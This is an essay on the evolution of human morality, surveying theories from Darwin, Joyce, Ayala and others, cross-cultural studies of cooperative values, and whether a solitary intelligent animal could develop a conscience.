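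If Ann refuses to help a notorious miser, an onlooker who sees only the refusal will think that Ann is a miser too. Simulations by Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein, published in 2001, suggested that people do better if they distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. To do that, they have to know why Ann refused, or at least whom she refused, and agree on what counts as a good excuse. This is much closer to moral judgement than anything the bats do. It also gives a biological reason for the habit Smith described of imagining how one's behaviour would look to a spectator.

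Besides withholding help, onlookers can choose other partners. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in a 2013 paper, *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality*, that competition for partners produced the human sense of fairness. Suppose that two equally good hunters catch ten kilos of meat together, and that either could find another partner who would split the catch evenly. A hunter who offers his partner three kilos will soon have no one to hunt with, while one who offers seven will attract partners but end up with less food than he could have had. Offering five kilos works best in the long run or, if one hunter contributes more than the other, a share in proportion to the contribution.

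This explains why fairness should involve particular shares, which a general readiness to return favours does not explain. Baumard and his co-authors also explain why people are fair when nobody is looking. A person who is fair only when it benefits him has to judge correctly every time whether anyone will find out, and one error can ruin his reputation. He may do better if he simply cares about fairness. The same argument could explain why Crusoe would still have a conscience on the island, where it no longer wins him any partners.

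But the equal split depends on assuming that both hunters have equally good alternatives. If one of them has nowhere else to go, he will accept three kilos, and under the theory the stronger hunter has no reason to offer more. Hume's rational but powerless creatures were in the same position, and could expect gentleness from us but not justice. A defender of the theory can reply that human ancestors were usually close enough in strength, and changed partners often enough, for a taste for equal treatment to evolve and later extend to the weak. This is possible, but it makes our concern for the powerless a side effect of bargaining among equals.

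### Bullies and hunting parties

Strong individuals may not need willing partners if they can simply take the meat, as dominant male chimpanzees often do. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that human foragers replaced this arrangement with what he called a "reverse dominance hierarchy". He found that members of mobile bands unite against any man who tries to boss the others about. They criticise and ridicule him, ignore his orders, and in serious cases expel or kill him.

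He later retold the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's story of Cephu, an Mbuti man in the Congo who secretly set his hunting net in front of everybody else's so that the animals would reach it first. The others mocked him. When he answered that he was an important man, they told him to go and be a chief somewhere else. His few families were too small a party to hunt with nets on their own, so the threat of being left alone was enough to make him apologise and hand over the meat.

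Punishing a bully is dangerous, so everyone would prefer someone else to do it. The economist Herbert Gintis, commenting on *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), suggests that hunting weapons solved this problem. Once any man could kill another who was asleep, physical strength gave much less protection. A group could then punish an offender at little risk, so leaders had to persuade people rather than force them.

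Boehm thinks that punishment by the group eventually led humans to evolve a conscience. In his account, bands killed, expelled or avoided people who couldn't restrain themselves, so those with better self-control left more children. His evidence for the punishment is much stronger than his evidence for its evolutionary effect. Ethnographers have seen bands shame and expel offenders, but nobody has measured which genes survived as a result, and recent foragers may differ from those of 100,000 years ago.

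Fear of the group would also explain only why people obey, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello tries to explain why they think the group's demands are legitimate. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he proposes two steps. In the first, several hundred thousand years ago, a change in the food supply forced early humans to forage together, so that each needed a partner to eat. Partners in a hunt have roles, such as driving the animal and waiting with the spear, and anyone who takes a role can do it well or badly. Tomasello thinks that people so came to see themselves and their partners as equivalent, subject to the same standards and equally deserving of the catch. A partner who did his part badly could expect a protest, and would accept it as fair because he would have protested too.

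Later, groups grew larger and competed with one another. People had to coordinate with group members they hardly knew, which they did through conventions everyone was expected to follow. The demands two partners had made of each other became demands that "we" make of anyone. On Tomasello's account, this is why moral norms seem to come from no one in particular.

Some of his evidence comes from children. In experiments that Katharina Hamann and colleagues published in 2011, pairs of three-year-olds ended up with unequal numbers of rewards. The luckier child was more likely to share equally if the two had pulled in the rewards together than if they had worked separately or simply found them. Chimpanzees were no more likely to share after working together. This fits the idea that collaboration prompts a sense of what each partner deserves. However, the children had already spent three years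 with adults who tell them to share, so the experiment cannot show whether their response evolved or was taught.

### Testing the theory in 60 societies, and then in 256

If morality exists to support cooperation, people everywhere should regard cooperative behaviour as good. Curry and colleagues tested this for seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They derived each from a problem in evolutionary biology or game theory. They count bravery and respect for superiors as cooperative because when rivals display their strength and the weaker one defers, both avoid a fight that would hurt them.

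The researchers sampled 60 societies, chosen to represent all regions of the world, from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and recorded whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

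The result is strong evidence against the view that anything can be a virtue somewhere, but the 99.9 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. The coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a favourable judgement, and these phrases are already favourable in English. Two of the three coders had helped write the paper. Before the three met and resolved their differences, the third, who did not know the hypothesis, agreed with the other two moderately well overall but hardly at all about dividing resources, a behaviour that turned up in only 9 of the 60 societies. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to show more of the seven values, so some of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down.

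Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They listed words for each of the seven values, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs containing 1.6 million words. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand (Curry and colleagues) | Same 60, coded by computer (Alfano and colleagues) | All 256, coded by computer (Alfano and colleagues) |
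|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery (by computer, also generosity) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The computer found most values far more often than the human coders had in the same 60 societies, largely because it marked many paragraphs that they had not. For family values, it marked 110 of the 138 paragraphs that the humans had marked, and 469 others. Alfano and colleagues report that the method matched the human codes about 80 per cent of the time. But only about 6 per cent of the paragraphs concerned family values, so a program that marked none of them would have matched the human codes 94 per cent of the time. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors were probably similar in the other 196 societies, so the true frequencies there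 are probably close to those in the original 60.

A more serious limitation is that word counts cannot distinguish praise from blame. A paragraph about why people should abandon their families would score as highly for family values as one about why they should not. The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers use the vocabulary of cooperation when they write about ethics in almost any society, but it adds little support for the claim that people approve of cooperation. The researchers also read some of the paragraphs and found awkward cases. The !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and have no ideal of the brave, aggressive man. Among the Pashtun, adults encourage children to steal from other houses and regard a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance.

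Newer work has mostly improved the tools for measuring the seven values. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) built a new word list from the judgements of many ordinary readers. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* (Nejat and Hazrati, 2025) tested a Persian translation of a questionnaire based on the values, and *Mapping Moral Dimensions in Italy* (Frisari, Kosic and Vecchione, 2026) found that scores on an Italian translation predicted people's politics and their willingness to behave immorally. Such studies can show that the seven values are a useful way to sort moral opinions, but not where those opinions came from.

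All of this work begins with a list of cooperative behaviours and looks for them. In *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025), researchers instead had AI models derive general categories from lists of acts that incur divine punishment, taken from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from modern ethnographies. This seems a better way to find out whether morality includes anything besides cooperation, because nobody decides in advance what to look for.

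### Norms about food, sex and being alone

Bloom, a psychologist who also commented on the 60-society study, objects that showing that people moralise cooperation is not enough to establish the theory. The theory also implies that they don't moralise other things, and they plainly seem to. People everywhere have moral views about masturbation and the treatment of corpses. When people are outraged at a man who has sex with a pig, Bloom says, it is not because he is a bad cooperator. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, cite the Hindu prohibition on killing cows, which they say has caused hunger and has nothing to do with how people treat one another. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly faults the theory for neglecting disgust and purity.

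Curry and colleagues reply that many of these norms will turn out to concern cooperation. Infidelity breaks an agreement between partners, for example, and Hindus may protect cows because they think of the cow as a mother or owe her gratitude. The explanation of infidelity is convincing, but they also suggest that people despise masturbation in men because it is a sign that a man can't attract a mate. With seven kinds of cooperation to draw on, they could probably explain almost any norm this way. They do make some predictions that could prove false, for instance that people will not moralise disgust where it solves no cooperative problem, as when someone avoids rotten food.

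Fitouchi, André and Baumard, two of whom also wrote the paper on partner choice, give a more systematic reply in *Moral disciplining*. Cooperation requires giving something up now for a later benefit, so a good partner needs self-control. They argue that people condemn drink, gluttony and other bodily pleasures, even when these are harmless in themselves, because they believe such pleasures weaken self-control and will make someone who indulges in them a worse neighbour or spouse.

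Fitouchi and Nettle, in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, tested this explanation in five experiments with more than 3,000 participants. They found that people link indulgence to weaker self-control and less cooperative behaviour, and condemn it for that reason. The results support the explanation, but they concern what people think now, not how the norms began. The explanation also fits some norms better than others. Gluttony and drunkenness are matters of self-control, but a person can eat pork in moderation and still break a rule against pork. Murray, Amaya and Jiménez-Leal, in *Purity is linked to cooperation but not necessarily through self-control*, accept the connection with cooperation but doubt that self-control has to explain it.

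Even if the reply succeeds, it explains only why the norms exist. Like the castaway's food taboo, a rule against drunkenness can arise from cooperation and still apply to someone who has no neighbours to let down.

In the remaining comment on the 60-society study, the philosopher David Wong suggests that morality has a second function, which is to order a person's own motives through ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. Curry and colleagues answer that people have many goals besides cooperation but that these are not moral ones. "For individuals acting alone," they write, "subjective preferences suffice." This restates the social conception of morality, which their data can't support because the coders recorded only the seven cooperative behaviours. Curry and colleagues did come across moral views about industry and laziness in the ethnographies, which could apply even to someone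 living alone, but they left these for later research.

### From helping to "I must"

If all the mechanisms work as described, they explain why people help relatives, return favours and avoid stingy partners. But Bloom points out that this behaviour is not yet morality, because people could simply like cooperation, as most of them like ice cream. Rats and dogs also cooperate, he says, and presumably have no notion of what is right.

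The philosopher Richard Joyce, in a 2006 book also called *The Evolution of Morality*, explains what is missing by distinguishing inhibitions from prohibitions. Some animals might never kill each other because they have a strong aversion to it. If one did kill, the others might be frightened or sad, but none would think that the killer had done something it must not do, regardless of what it wanted, or that it deserved to suffer. Joyce holds that a moral judgement involves such thoughts, and that sympathy, however strong, is not enough to produce one.

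He then suggests why it would have been useful to have such thoughts:

1. Cooperation often pays in the long run, but people give too much weight to what they can get immediately.
2. Someone who only calculates his advantage can therefore talk himself into cheating.
3. Someone who thinks that cheating is forbidden, whatever he happens to want, has less room to argue with himself, and feels guilty if he cheats anyway.
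4. He therefore cooperates more reliably, and others prefer him as a partner.
5. So natural selection favoured a tendency to think in this way.

Joyce argues that a moral prohibition supports cooperation better than a stronger desire to cooperate would, because desires come and go, whereas a prohibition seems to hold even when the desire has gone. A prohibition also applies to other people. If cheating is wrong, and not just something I dislike, I have grounds for demanding that you stop, and we can all condemn the cheat together. Curry and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Bloom, drawing on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who thinks that people experience moral demands as external because this helps them to cooperate.

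Joyce offers his account as a plausible hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Its third step matters most for the solitary agent, because its benefit doesn't depend on company. A man alone with his seed corn in February may also be tempted to overvalue what he can have now, and the thought "I must not eat this" could save his life. The fourth step does require company, because it involves other people rewarding a person for being reliable.

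Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats morality more as an invention than as an instinct. He thinks our ancestors lived in groups rather like those of chimpanzees. They cared about each other enough to stay together but not enough to do so peacefully. An ally would help one day and desert his friend the next, when he badly wanted something, and everyone then spent hours making up. Kitcher calls these lapses "altruism failures". Things improved when people became able to recognise a rule and hold back an impulse because of it. At first they probably obeyed from fear of punishment, and later also from shame or a sense of belonging.

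Once the members of a band had language, they could discuss which rules to have. Different bands tried different rules, and the more successful codes spread. Kitcher suggests that one widespread addition was the belief in an unseen being who watches what people do when no one else can. Such a belief would make people keep the rules in private, which is one way norms that began between people could come to govern someone who is alone.

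Joyce and Kitcher would make different predictions about a person who had never met another human being. If Joyce is right, the person might have inherited a readiness to think of some acts as forbidden, but it might never develop without company, just as a child who hears no language does not learn to speak. Kitcher's view implies that the person would have no moral code, because people work out moral codes together over generations.

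Charles Darwin gave intelligence a larger role, but he too started with social animals. He thought that an animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its mind had developed far enough. Intelligence and cooperation seem to have increased together in the human lineage, so human evolution cannot show whether an intelligent animal with solitary ancestors might develop a sense that some acts are forbidden in another way, perhaps from the need to save its own food for winter.

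## Is the moral sense an adaptation for group life or a by-product of intelligence?

If Joyce's account is correct, the human moral sense is an adaptation, a trait that spread because it aided survival or reproduction. It could instead be a by-product, a consequence of another trait that selection did not favour for its own sake. Blood is red, for example, because selection favoured haemoglobin for carrying oxygen, and haemoglobin happens to be red. Ayala thinks moral capacity came with human intelligence in much the same way. Darwin thought it required both intelligence and social instincts.

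These accounts disagree about whether an animal as clever as we are would have a moral sense if its ancestors had all lived alone. Ayala's account implies that it should, while Joyce's gives us no reason to expect one. Darwin's is harder to apply to this case, because the answer depends on how he thought a conscience develops.

### Darwin's four steps

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, which he published in 1871 and revised in 1874, made a claim about animals in general. He thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed as far as ours, or nearly as far. He counted the affection between parents and their young among the social instincts. His argument has four steps:

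1. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and do things for them. These feelings extend only to its own group, not to the whole species.
2. An animal with a highly developed mind constantly remembers what it has done and why. It feels dissatisfied, or even miserable, when it remembers that a lasting social instinct gave way to an impulse that was stronger at the time but soon passed.
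3. Once the animals have language, they can tell one another how each should act for the common good. Public opinion then becomes the main guide to conduct, because sympathy makes each animal care about praise and blame.
4. Habit strengthens the social instincts, and with them obedience to the wishes of the group.

The second step is meant to explain why a man who was too frightened to save someone from drowning regrets it afterwards. Darwin thought that social instincts last longer than fear or hunger, not that they are stronger. Fear goes away with the danger, and nobody can vividly recall hunger after a meal, but concern for others is always present. When the man thinks back, he still feels sympathy but no longer feels the fear that stopped him.

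Darwin illustrates this with swallows, which often desert their late broods to migrate. He cites an observer who examined 36 nests in late autumn over two years and found dead young in 12 of them. While the mother is feeding her chicks, Darwin says, her maternal instinct is probably stronger than the urge to migrate. But the urge lasts all day, and she leaves at a moment when the chicks are out of sight. When she arrives in the south, the urge is gone. If her mind were as active as ours, Darwin says, she could not stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger, and would feel an "agony of remorse".

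No other swallow blames her, so in Darwin's view a social instinct and a good memory are enough for remorse, and public opinion and habit only strengthen it or direct it towards particular acts. But the swallow has chicks to feel remorse about, so her case doesn't show that a creature with nobody to care for could feel the same.

### Remorse, or only the recognition of a mistake?

Darwin's cousin Hensleigh Wedgwood doubted that the second step could produce a conscience. Darwin had written in the first edition that a pointer, a dog bred to stand still and point at game, would tell itself after chasing a hare that it ought to have pointed. Wedgwood objected in a letter of early 1871 that when the dog looks back, it only remembers the two impulses and no longer feels either, and the chase was more vivid. At most it would wonder what had made it run. He said that weighing one satisfaction against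 another can lead to "the recognition of a mistake" but never to shame, which comes from knowing that someone we respect disapproves. In his view, the dog slinks back because its master is angry. In a second letter he asked what takes the master's place when a person fails in a moral duty, having already suggested that it is the disapproval of other people, which we come to share.

In his reply of 3 March 1871, Darwin conceded that the pointer was "a faulty illustration", because the instinct to point is not always present as the social instincts are. He had brought in the dog because of the word "ought", about which he admitted he was "muddled". Six days later he wrote to Wedgwood again and defended a different case, in which saving a drowning man would be so risky that no one would blame a bystander for staying on the bank. A bystander with a noble nature, he argued, might still repent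 of not having tried. But he thought that people regret lapses in temperance solely because they care what others think. In a private note after the exchange, he considered giving more importance to praise and blame in the next edition, and much less to the endurance of the social instincts.

Darwin guessed that Wedgwood would say the bystander looks at his own conduct as if it were another man's, and feels the blame he would give that man. Smith would have said something similar. But if the risk was that great, the bystander would not blame another man for staying on the bank either. His remorse seems to come from caring about the man who drowned, which supports Darwin's view that sympathy can cause remorse without an imagined spectator. Wedgwood's explanation fits the pointer better, because the dog did not fail anyone it cared about, except perhaps its master.

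### Ayala's three abilities

Ayala (1987), in *The Biological Roots of Morality*, leaves the social instincts out. By "ethical behaviour" he means the urge to judge human actions as good or bad, whether or not one then does what is good. He argues that three abilities are necessary for it and together sufficient:

- foreseeing the consequences of one's own actions;
- making value judgements, which means seeing some things or deeds as more desirable than others;
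- choosing between courses of action.

His example is a man who shoots his enemy. Pulling the trigger is a moral act only if the man can foresee that the bullet will kill, regards his enemy's death as better or worse than the enemy's survival, and could have chosen not to shoot.

Ayala connects all three abilities with intelligence, and intelligence with tools. Walking upright freed our ancestors' hands to make things. Someone who makes a knife has to see it as a means to an end that does not exist yet, so natural selection favoured those who were better at looking ahead and thinking in general terms. When these powers had developed far enough, people could also judge actions as right or wrong. Ayala compares this to water, which warms gradually but begins to boil at a particular temperature. He thinks that no other animal has reached that point, and that ethical behaviour has no causal connection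 with the social behaviour of animals.

In a later essay, *The Difference of Being Human*, Ayala (2010) calls the moral sense an "exaptation", a feature that evolved for one use and later acquired another, as feathers seem to have evolved for warmth before birds used them to fly. One of his reasons for denying that it is an adaptation is that merely judging an action, unlike performing one, probably doesn't affect how many children a person has.

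This separates judging from acting too sharply. In Joyce's hypothesis, moral judgement spread because thinking that cheating is forbidden stopped people from cheating and so made them better partners. Judgements also affect the person judged, who may lose partners or be driven out of the band. Ayala allows that the moral sense could have become an adaptation later, if it led people to cooperate and so helped their groups do better. That brings his account much closer to Joyce's, though they would still disagree about how moral judgement began.

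Ayala's other reason is that moral codes differ greatly and change quickly, whereas a moral sense that evolved together with culture should have produced a more uniform morality. But his own comparison with language weakens this argument. He points out that an inborn capacity for language does not determine whether someone speaks Spanish or Chinese. Similarly, natural selection could have favoured moral capacity directly and left most of the code to culture.

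### What happened to the social instincts

Ayala presents Darwin as agreeing with him. He quotes Darwin's proposition about social animals, including the words "well-marked social instincts", but then explains it as the claim that a moral sense is a necessary consequence of high intellectual powers. This explanation leaves out the social instincts and so changes Darwin's claim a good deal, from one about clever social animals to one about clever animals of any kind.

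It also attributes to Darwin a view he was arguing against. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, shows that Darwin wanted to trace morality to parental love and other social instincts rather than to self-interested reasoning. Hale is right about Darwin but overstates how many earlier writers had derived morality from reason, since Hume had denied that reason alone can move anyone. In a letter quoted in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature*, Darwin called intellectual activity the "secondary basis of conscience", meaning it developed later. He added that he saw no evidence that humans had ever been non-social.

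Ayala is right that Darwin's account makes conscience a consequence of other traits, at least at first. The social instincts are adaptations, and conscience appears when an animal that has them also becomes intelligent. Darwin adds that tribes with more loyal and sympathetic members would defeat other tribes, which gives selection a further role. Someone could therefore call the moral sense a by-product and still think that no solitary animal would have one. Whether a solitary animal could have one depends on whether intelligence can produce a moral sense without social instincts.

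Ayala's definition of moral behaviour makes it hard for him to say that intelligence alone can produce it. In his 2010 essay, people behave morally when they take the effects of their actions on others into account "in a sympathetic way", but sympathy is not one of the three abilities he traces to intelligence. A poisoner uses all three when he foresees that a dose will kill, prefers that outcome and chooses to give it. If moral behaviour requires sympathy, the three abilities are not sufficient for it, and in this essay Ayala calls them only "necessary".

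He does say that human empathy comes from our intelligence, which lets us understand how things harm or benefit other people and how they feel about it. But a torturer needs the same understanding. Darwin describes someone who has the intelligence without the sympathy, and whose bad desires are strong. Only fear of punishment and the belief that considering others serves his long-term interest restrain him. Darwin calls him "essentially a bad man", even though he can be perfectly prudent.

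We might apply Ayala's 1987 definition, which mentions only the urge to judge, to an agent that has the three abilities but has never lived in a group. It can foresee that eating its seed now would mean starving in spring, prefer to go hungry today, and leave the seed alone, but this is only prudence. To have a moral sense, it would have to think that eating the seed was wrong, not just a bad way to get what it wants.

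Whether Ayala's second ability supplies this thought depends on what "value judgement" means. He says that values can be economic or gastronomic as well as ethical, so preferring one soup to another seems to count. If so, the never-social agent has all three abilities and may have nothing beyond prudence. If "value judgement" means judging that an act is right or wrong, the three abilities are enough, but only because they already include the one he set out to explain. In the 1987 paper, Ayala distinguishes evaluating an action as good or evil from evaluating it by its "practical consequences", but foresight, preference and choice account only for the practical kind.

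The best support for his position is probably the power of abstraction, which he says value judgements depend on. An agent that can group actions into general classes can form a rule, such as never eating seed, and notice when it has broken the rule. This goes beyond wanting to avoid hunger. But it is not obvious why the agent should reproach itself for breaking the rule when doing so would not harm it.

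### Could a clever turtle feel an "ought"?

Darwin's condition excludes fewer animals than it appears to. He names lions and tigers as species that are not social, but says that they no doubt sympathise with their own young. Since parental affection counts as a social instinct, an intelligent tigress could presumably acquire a conscience, even if only about her cubs. An animal with no social instincts at all would have to be one whose parents and young ignore each other. Sea turtles are close enough, since the mother buries her eggs on a beach and goes back to sea, and the hatchlings look after themselves.

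Suppose that a turtle became as intelligent as a human being. It has a strong urge to return to a certain beach to nest, but one year it stops on the way to eat jellyfish and misses the season. Darwin's own principles suggest that it would have a kind of conscience about this:

1. In any animal, an unsatisfied instinct causes dissatisfaction.
2. An animal with an active mind cannot help remembering times when a passing impulse defeated a more lasting one.
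3. When it remembers them, the passing impulse has faded and the lasting one has not, so it feels that it would have been better to follow the lasting one.
4. To feel this is to feel that one ought to have acted differently.
5. So a clever animal with a lasting instinct of any kind could feel that it ought to have acted differently.

Darwin makes all of the first four points somewhere in the chapter, although he usually has social animals in mind. He describes a goose that could not fly and set out on foot, at the usual season, on a migration of probably more than a thousand miles. Despite what he had told Wedgwood, he kept the remark that a pointer ought to point in the second edition, where he explains "ought" as awareness that a rule of conduct exists, "however it may have originated". He also defines a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve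 or disapprove of them. The turtle would meet that definition, because the definition doesn't mention anyone else.

Darwin could resist the argument by denying that solitary animals have instincts that last long enough. Hunger ends with a meal, self-preservation is felt only in danger, and the turtle's urge to reach the beach may fade after the season, like the swallow's urge to migrate. If the urge has faded by the time the turtle thinks back, it may feel nothing. This is why he gave up the pointer as an illustration. But whether only social instincts last is a question of fact about each species, and Darwin mentions some awkward cases. He suggests in a footnote that hatred may be the most persistent feeling, and that an early human's conscience would have reproached him for *not* taking revenge. In this account, an impulse has authority because it lasts, and unkind impulses can last too.

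Wedgwood's objection still stands, because the turtle would only recognise that it had made a mistake. It would not feel that it deserved anyone's anger, and if it had never met a creature that could be angry with it, it might have no idea of deserving anger. Joyce would therefore say that it lacks moral judgement. But the turtle's "ought" would differ from a calculation of its interests, because it might wish it had gone to the beach even if nesting brought it no benefit. So if a solitary animal has a lasting instinct, Darwin's mechanism could in principle give it something between prudence and guilt. Social instincts seem necessary only for the part of conscience that concerns other creatures.

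### What a clever bee would think right

Darwin thought that an intelligent social animal could have a conscience without sharing our moral code. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would interfere.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls, so he doubted that bees would choose a milder method.

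The writer Frances Power Cobbe, a friend of Darwin's, thought that the example discredited his whole theory. She argued that if our moral sense is only what suited our ancestors, it is a local prejudice that better-informed beings on Mars would find laughable. Stone explains in *Darwinism and Morality in Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904)* that Cobbe placed the source of morality in God, so that moral requirements would stay the same however we had evolved. Cobbe also thought that what is right can differ from what is useful to a species. She warned that if everyone accepted Darwin's theory, it would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind", a judgement she stood by in 1883.

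Darwin hoped that not many people's belief in virtue was so weak. His more substantial reply was that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community. In an April 1871 letter to Cobbe, Emma Darwin passed on her husband's view that the principle of acting for the good of others would still "hold sovereign sway" even in the hive. On this view, bees and humans share a basic principle but apply it in different conditions.

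Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, points out that Darwin's answer to Sidgwick creates a problem for this answer to Cobbe. If whatever serves the community is right, and killing infant girls served some communities, then those communities were right to do it. Darwin probably did not believe that, but he gives no principle that would excuse the bees and condemn the people. Saying that the bees act for others does not solve the problem, since the brothers they kill are also others.

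Arabella Buckley, a popular science writer, observed in 1881 that ants are devoted to the community but show no sympathy for one another as individuals. Her distinction helps explain what is odd about Darwin's bees. Darwin groups devotion and sympathy together as "social instincts", and even calls sympathy the foundation stone of the social instinct. If bees have only devotion, then intelligent bees would lack the feeling he thinks conscience rests on. If they also had sympathy, they might hesitate to kill their brothers, and Sidgwick would have been right to expect a milder solution.

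In a 1985 essay, Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, applied the same reasoning to extraterrestrials and asked whether rape is wrong on Andromeda. A year later he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson imagined an intelligent alien species whose members considered cannibalism, incest and eating one another's faeces highly moral. Real termites eat faeces to replace the gut microbes they lose when they moult, so an intelligent termite might consider it shameful to refuse. Ruse concludes that moral principles depend on the nature of each species, and that we think of ours as objective because this makes us cooperate better.

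Aliens that gain by returning favours might well come to value reciprocity, since the reasons it benefits them do not depend on their planet. But all these creatures are social. If morality exists only because it helps a species to cooperate, an intelligent species with a solitary history would have no morality at all, rather than one we found repugnant, unless something like the turtle's "ought" developed in another way.

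### If evolution could have given us other values

In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street used this dependence on evolution to argue against realism about value. Realists hold that some claims about what is good or right are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Street's premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. For example, we tend to think we have reason to stay alive and look after our children, and creatures that thought otherwise would have left few descendants. A realist has to say whether this influence is related to the independent truths about value.

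- If it has nothing to do with them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.
- If it is connected with them, the realist presumably thinks that our ancestors survived because they could perceive these truths. But there is a simpler explanation. Parents who value their children look after them, and the children survive whether or not the parents are right to value them.

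Street gives up realism and says that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. Her argument is broader than Cobbe's because it covers all values, not only moral ones, so a realist cannot avoid it by limiting realism to prudence. The judgement that one has reason to stay alive is among those that selection would have favoured most strongly, in turtles as well as in people.

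David Enoch, a realist, replied in 2010 that the match between our values and the truth need not be a coincidence even if neither explains the other. If survival is good, at least to some degree, then many of our values will be roughly correct, because selection has led us to value what helps us survive. Street objects that such replies assume the truth of a value judgement while our value judgements are in doubt. Enoch can answer that we could not defend any way of forming beliefs without relying on some of our beliefs, just as we can't check our eyesight without looking at something. This is a fair answer to a general sceptic. But the clever bees could also use Enoch's argument to conclude that their values were roughly correct, since killing their brothers helps the hive to survive.

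Sidgwick gave an older reply, based on reason, in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876). He argued that if we distrusted the moral faculty because it had developed gradually, we would have to distrust all our faculties, including those we used to reach the theory of evolution. He added that higher mathematics came much later than morality. Lillehammer thinks this misses the point, which is how easily our moral beliefs could have been different. Simple arithmetic would probably have come out the same in many more of the ways we might have evolved, since miscounting predators is dangerous however a species lives.

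Sidgwick has a better answer in *The Methods of Ethics*. He claims that some moral principles are self-evident, including that we ought to aim at our own good and that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. The philosopher Peter Singer has used this idea against the evolutionary argument. He accepts that evolution could easily have given us different sympathies, but thinks reason can discover principles that do not depend on them. If bees could not see that their brothers' good matters, that would not count against the principle, just as their ignorance of geometry does not count against geometry.

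Lillehammer raises several difficulties with these principles. They are so general that they may not determine what to do about the bees until we add a theory of what is good for someone, and Sidgwick and Darwin already disagreed about that. They can also conflict. Sidgwick ended his book unable to show that sacrificing one's own good for the general good is more rational than refusing to. Finally, the concepts we use to state the principles may themselves reflect the conditions of human life.

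If Singer is right despite these difficulties, the clever turtle could discover the same principles we did. The principle about its own good would apply to it every day. It could also work out that the good of others matters equally, without ever meeting anyone or feeling sympathy. But it might accept that conclusion without caring about it, and Darwin's theory gives no reason to expect it to care.

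## What do intelligent animals that live alone show?

Sea turtles are not very intelligent, so we can't find out how an intelligent one would feel about missing a nesting season. The closest substitutes are fairly intelligent animals that spend most of their lives alone. According to an influential theory, high intelligence evolved because animals had to deal with their companions. If that were true without exception, there might be no such animals, and we could never observe intelligence without a social history.

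### Why Crusoe needed Friday

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) set out the theory after noticing that apes seem cleverer than they need to be. In laboratories, they solve problems that require reasoning. But the gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had little to do except eat, sleep and play. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying one another.

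Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with other apes. A companion reacts to what you do, so a social problem changes as you try to solve it, like a chess position. Rivals also belong to the same breeding population, so whenever cleverer animals leave more young, the next generation has to be cleverer still to get ahead. His example was Robinson Crusoe, whose life became intellectually difficult only when Friday arrived.

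Humphrey thought that group life also produced sympathy, meaning a tendency to make another's goals partly one's own, and that sympathy gives rise to a kind of morality. If he was right, intelligence and morality have a common cause and would often occur together even if neither produced the other. An intelligent but solitary species would then be the place to look for intelligence without morality. He named orangutans as a possible example, and wolves as a possible example of the opposite. He admitted that it was easy to explain away species that didn't fit his theory, because there were no agreed measures of intelligence or social complexity.

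### Group size or fruit

Later researchers mostly measured brains. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tends to make up a larger share of the brain in primates that live in larger groups. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did across more than 140 primate species. Fruit-eaters had larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so an animal that lives on it has to remember where and when to look. Fruit also supplies more energy than leaves, and brains use a lot of energy.

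*Why big brains?*, a 2021 comparison of primates and carnivores, also found that diet appeared in all the best models of primate brain size, though it found some connection with sociality too. In carnivores, it found a connection only with ecology. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that both factors influenced how primate brain size evolved.

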